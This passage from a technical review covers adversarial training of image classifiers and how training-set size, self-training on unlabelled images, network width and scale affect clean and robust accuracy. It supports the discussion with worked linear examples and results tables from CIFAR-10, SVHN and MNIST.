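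An L∞ attack prevents this cancellation. It lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, and noise makes the weights larger in absolute value, whichever way it points. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n. With high probability, the averaged weights have a robust error of at most 1 percent if

$$n\;\ge\;\begin{cases}1 & \text{for } \varepsilon\le\tfrac14 d^{-1/4},\\[2pt] c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d & \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4}\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac14,\end{cases}$$

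where c is a constant. In the upper range, doubling the budget quadruples the number of examples. With 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the requirement grows about 55-fold from one end of that range to the other.

This worked example uses 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 and σ = 5. The table gives typical accuracies, in percent, for weights averaged over one, two or four examples.

| Examples | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.25 |
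|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >99.9 | 99 | 77 | 47 |
| 2 | >99.9 | >99.9 | 99 | 93 |
| 4 | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 |

The best possible classifier is almost perfect at all four budgets, so this task has no conflict between clean and robust accuracy. All of the loss in the top row comes from a lack of data, and that loss grows with ε.

A better learning algorithm would not help much. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, at the highest noise level, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50 percent if it sees fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of the class means is close to zero, and an attacker can cancel it with a fixed shift, as in Bhagoji's proof. The learner then cannot tell the two classes apart. More data moves the estimate away from zero, so the attacker needs a larger budget to cancel it.

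The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is either −1 or 1, so a classifier that rounds its input removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example at all those budgets. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

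Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using several training budgets. The networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. For almost every test budget, the best network had been trained at the largest budget tried. Sridhar's group later found much the same on CIFAR-10.

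### A perfect predictor that training misses

A shortage of data can also explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) analysed linear regression without noise, where the true predictor makes no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. They proved that adding correctly labelled perturbed examples to the training set can still raise clean error.

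Suppose an input has three features and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₃, so the true weights are (2, 0, 2). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest squared length, (0, 0, 2). If the perturbed version (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 2, is added to the training data, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 2). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away.

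The effect on clean error depends on how much each feature varies in new inputs. If the features are uncorrelated and the first two have mean squares of 1 and 10, the expected squared error is 4 for the original weights and 4 − 3 + 10 = 11 for the new ones. The same perturbation reduces the error if there is a second clean example, (0, 1, 0) with output 0. Training on perturbed data then finds the true weights exactly, while training on clean data alone still has an error of 4.

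*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) makes the same point with a staircase-shaped function. With few examples, ordinary training fits a nearly correct straight line, while robust training has to flatten the curve around each example and bends it badly elsewhere. More examples shrink this difference.

The extra examples don't need human labels. Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, a method that several groups proposed in 2019.

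1. Train an ordinary predictor on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new predictor on both sets, with a loss on the clean inputs and a loss on their perturbed versions.

In the example with one training point, the new predictor must still output 2 for both (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Among the weights that do so, robust self-training picks those whose outputs on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. The resulting weights are about (1.82, 0.18, 2), with an error of 0.36. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training's clean error is never higher than the ordinary predictor's and that its robust error equals its clean error.

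The theorem cannot explain why the loss of clean accuracy grows with ε. If a small step in some direction doesn't change a linear predictor's output, a large step doesn't either, so the size of the perturbation has no effect. Raghunathan and colleagues measured this loss on CIFAR-10 at three L∞ budgets, using 500,000 unlabelled images. "Attacked" means accuracy under PGD at the training budget.

| Budget | Ordinary: clean | Adversarial: clean | Attacked | Self-training: clean | Attacked |
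|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63 | 94.15 | 85.59 | 95.58 | 88.74 |
| 2/255 | 94.63 | 92.69 | 77.87 | 95.15 | 83.50 |
| 8/255 | 95.2 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Robust self-training had higher accuracy on clean images than ordinary training at 1/255 and 2/255, but was 3.4 points behind at 8/255. The 8/255 result comes from a larger network because the smaller one could fit attacked training images only at small budgets.

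However, the ordinary networks in this table were trained without extra images. When the larger one used the same 500,000 images in ordinary self-training, its clean accuracy rose 1.2 points to 96.4 percent. With the extra images, then, robust training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 without them. If the smaller ordinary network also gained 1.2 points, its clean accuracy would be slightly higher than that of both robust ones. On this fairer comparison, extra data removed roughly half of the clean-accuracy loss at each budget, or somewhat more at 2/255. Each network was attacked only at its own training budget, so the table does not show how extra data affects robustness at other budgets.

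### When more data makes clean accuracy worse

More data may even widen the loss if the adversary is strong enough. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied Gaussian classes with a linear classifier whose weights must lie between −W and W. They measured its loss on clean inputs as the training set grew. When every feature has the same mean μ, their theorem distinguishes three cases:

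- If ε is well below μ, more data always lowers the clean loss.
- If ε is just below μ, the loss falls, rises and then falls again. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.
- If ε is at least μ, more data eventually raises the loss.

The harm above μ comes from the conflict between features described in the last section. Let u be the average of yx over the training examples for one feature. Robust training picks the weight w that maximises wu − ε|w|. This weight is zero whenever u lies between −ε and ε. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, chance often pushes u past 1.5 in a small training set, and the classifier then keeps a feature that helps on clean inputs. The average weight is 0.30W with four examples, 0.16W with sixteen and less than 0.01W with a hundred. More data brings the classifier closer to the robust optimum, which gives the feature zero weight.

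The middle case of the theorem is doubtful because its proof appears to use a wrong formula. For u between 0 and ε, the formula sets the weight to −W, but a weight of zero gives a higher value of wu − ε|w|. If the weight is set to zero instead, more data always helps when ε is below μ, and the middle case disappears. The pattern may still occur in other models. When Min and colleagues simulated a classifier that only chooses a threshold, with μ = σ = 1, more data first raised and then lowered the clean error for budgets between 0.7 and 1.0.

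They also built a simple two-dimensional task in which more training data always hurts when the budget is large. The points lie in separate columns, and within each column the two classes sit opposite each other at heights μ and −μ. If ε is larger than 2μ, protecting one training point pushes the boundary past the opposite point in its column, so each new column in the training set adds a mistake on clean inputs. If ε is smaller than 2μ, the trained classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, regardless of the number of training examples.

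Raghunathan and colleagues found that, unlike in these strong-adversary cases, extra images raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at all the budgets they tested, 1, 2 and 8/255. When they trained on smaller parts of CIFAR-10, adversarial training lost more clean accuracy relative to ordinary training. Some features may still be too weak to survive an attack of 8/255, but the benefit of better estimates evidently outweighs any harm from discarding those features.

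### The gap between training and test images

If a lack of data does more harm at larger budgets, the gap between robust performance on training and test images should widen as ε grows. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) reports this pattern for ResNet-18 trained at budgets from 0 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. The gap was already large at 2/255.

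Their theory links this growth to the same jumps in the gradient, proportional to ε, that make training unstable at large budgets. For a convex loss and a single pass through n training images, the expected gap in loss is at most

$$2\varepsilon L_z\,\alpha L T\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\big(\text{terms that also grow with }\varepsilon\big).$$

Here α is the step size, T is the number of updates, L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. The left-hand term is zero without an attack, but with one it does not shrink as n grows, so the bound does not imply that more data would close the gap. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and it assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for non-convex losses, and it too grows with ε.

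Robust overfitting depends on the budget too. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained networks at several budgets and found no robust overfitting at small ones. They argue that when the perturbation is large, a fully confident label is inappropriate for images near the boundary between classes. Late in training, the network memorises these labels and loses robustness on new images.

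To support this, they trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Which images are difficult therefore depends largely on the dataset, but the agreement doesn't show that their labels are inappropriate. An unusual picture of a frog could have an appropriate label and still be difficult for both networks because CIFAR-10 has too few others like it.

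To stop the memorising, Dong and colleagues keep a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalise predictions that depart from it. With ResNet-18 at 8/255, ordinary adversarial training reached 47.74 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 41.84 percent at the end. Adding the penalty raised these to 50.59 and 49.62 percent, which cut the late fall from 5.9 points to about 1 without any new images. But accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by less than three points, so robust overfitting accounts for only a small part of the gap between training and test accuracy.

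### Wider networks and stronger penalties

Network size does not seem to prevent adversarial training from fitting CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues gave every training image a random label and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES at 8/255. The network reached nearly 100 percent robust accuracy on those images, even though random labels require a much more complicated decision boundary than real ones. Standard adversarial training failed on the random labels, but it succeeded when the loss began with clean images and gradually shifted to attacked ones, so the failure was due to optimisation.

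Fitting 50,000 images and the space around them is still much easier than being robust on every image that could occur. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 theoretical result that a strictly robust classifier may need capacity that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even when the classes are well separated. Larger networks could therefore improve test accuracy after training accuracy has reached its limit.

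Wider networks do improve adversarial robustness, but only if the weight on robustness in training rises with width. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Wu, Chen and colleagues separated robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and no perturbation in the ball may change its prediction. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the prediction is correct.

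They trained 34-layer WideResNets of three widths with TRADES at 8/255 and varied the penalty weight (λ in their notation, β in the first section). The attack is 20-step PGD.

| Width | λ | Clean | Stability | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
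| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

At a fixed λ of 6, widening the network raised clean accuracy but lowered stability, and the widest network was no more robust than the middle one. The best λ doubled from 9 to 18 as the width went from 1 to 10. With the best λ for each width, stability was about 72 percent for all three networks, and both clean and robust accuracy rose by 8.4 points from the narrowest to the widest. So the wider networks were more robust because they classified more clean images correctly, not because their predictions were harder to change.

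Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. For very wide networks, their upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the input grows with the square root of the width. They also measured faster changes in wider networks during training. All their experiments used a budget of 8/255, so they don't show whether the best λ also changes with the budget. Comparing budgets at a single λ could favour one by accident, just as comparing widths only at λ = 6 would have favoured the middle network.

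### How far scale has closed the gap

The robust accuracies above come mostly from PGD, which can overstate the benefit of extra data, but the benefit also appears under AutoAttack. With a method that adjusts λ to the width automatically, Wu and colleagues reached 54.73 percent at 8/255 using only the CIFAR-10 training set and a WideResNet-34-10. With additional unlabelled images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 60.02 percent. Doubling its width helped less than the extra data had, raising accuracy to 61.84 percent.

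Generated images have brought further gains. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic ones. Their best network had about 94 percent clean accuracy and 74 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mądry's network had 87.3 percent clean accuracy, so the newer network recovered most of the original loss on clean images, and its robust accuracy was far higher. This is strong evidence that limited data and model size caused much of the loss at this budget.

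Scale may not remove the remaining errors, because the curves that Bartoldson's group fitted to their results level off at about 90 percent robust accuracy, and approaching that level would take an impractical amount of computation. The group also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 percent too, because some of the attacks had made the original label wrong. Addepalli's group found that attacks on robust networks tend to add visible features of other classes, so doubtful labels may matter more at 8/255 as networks improve. Even so, the best of these networks reached 74 percent, about 16 points below the estimate for people.
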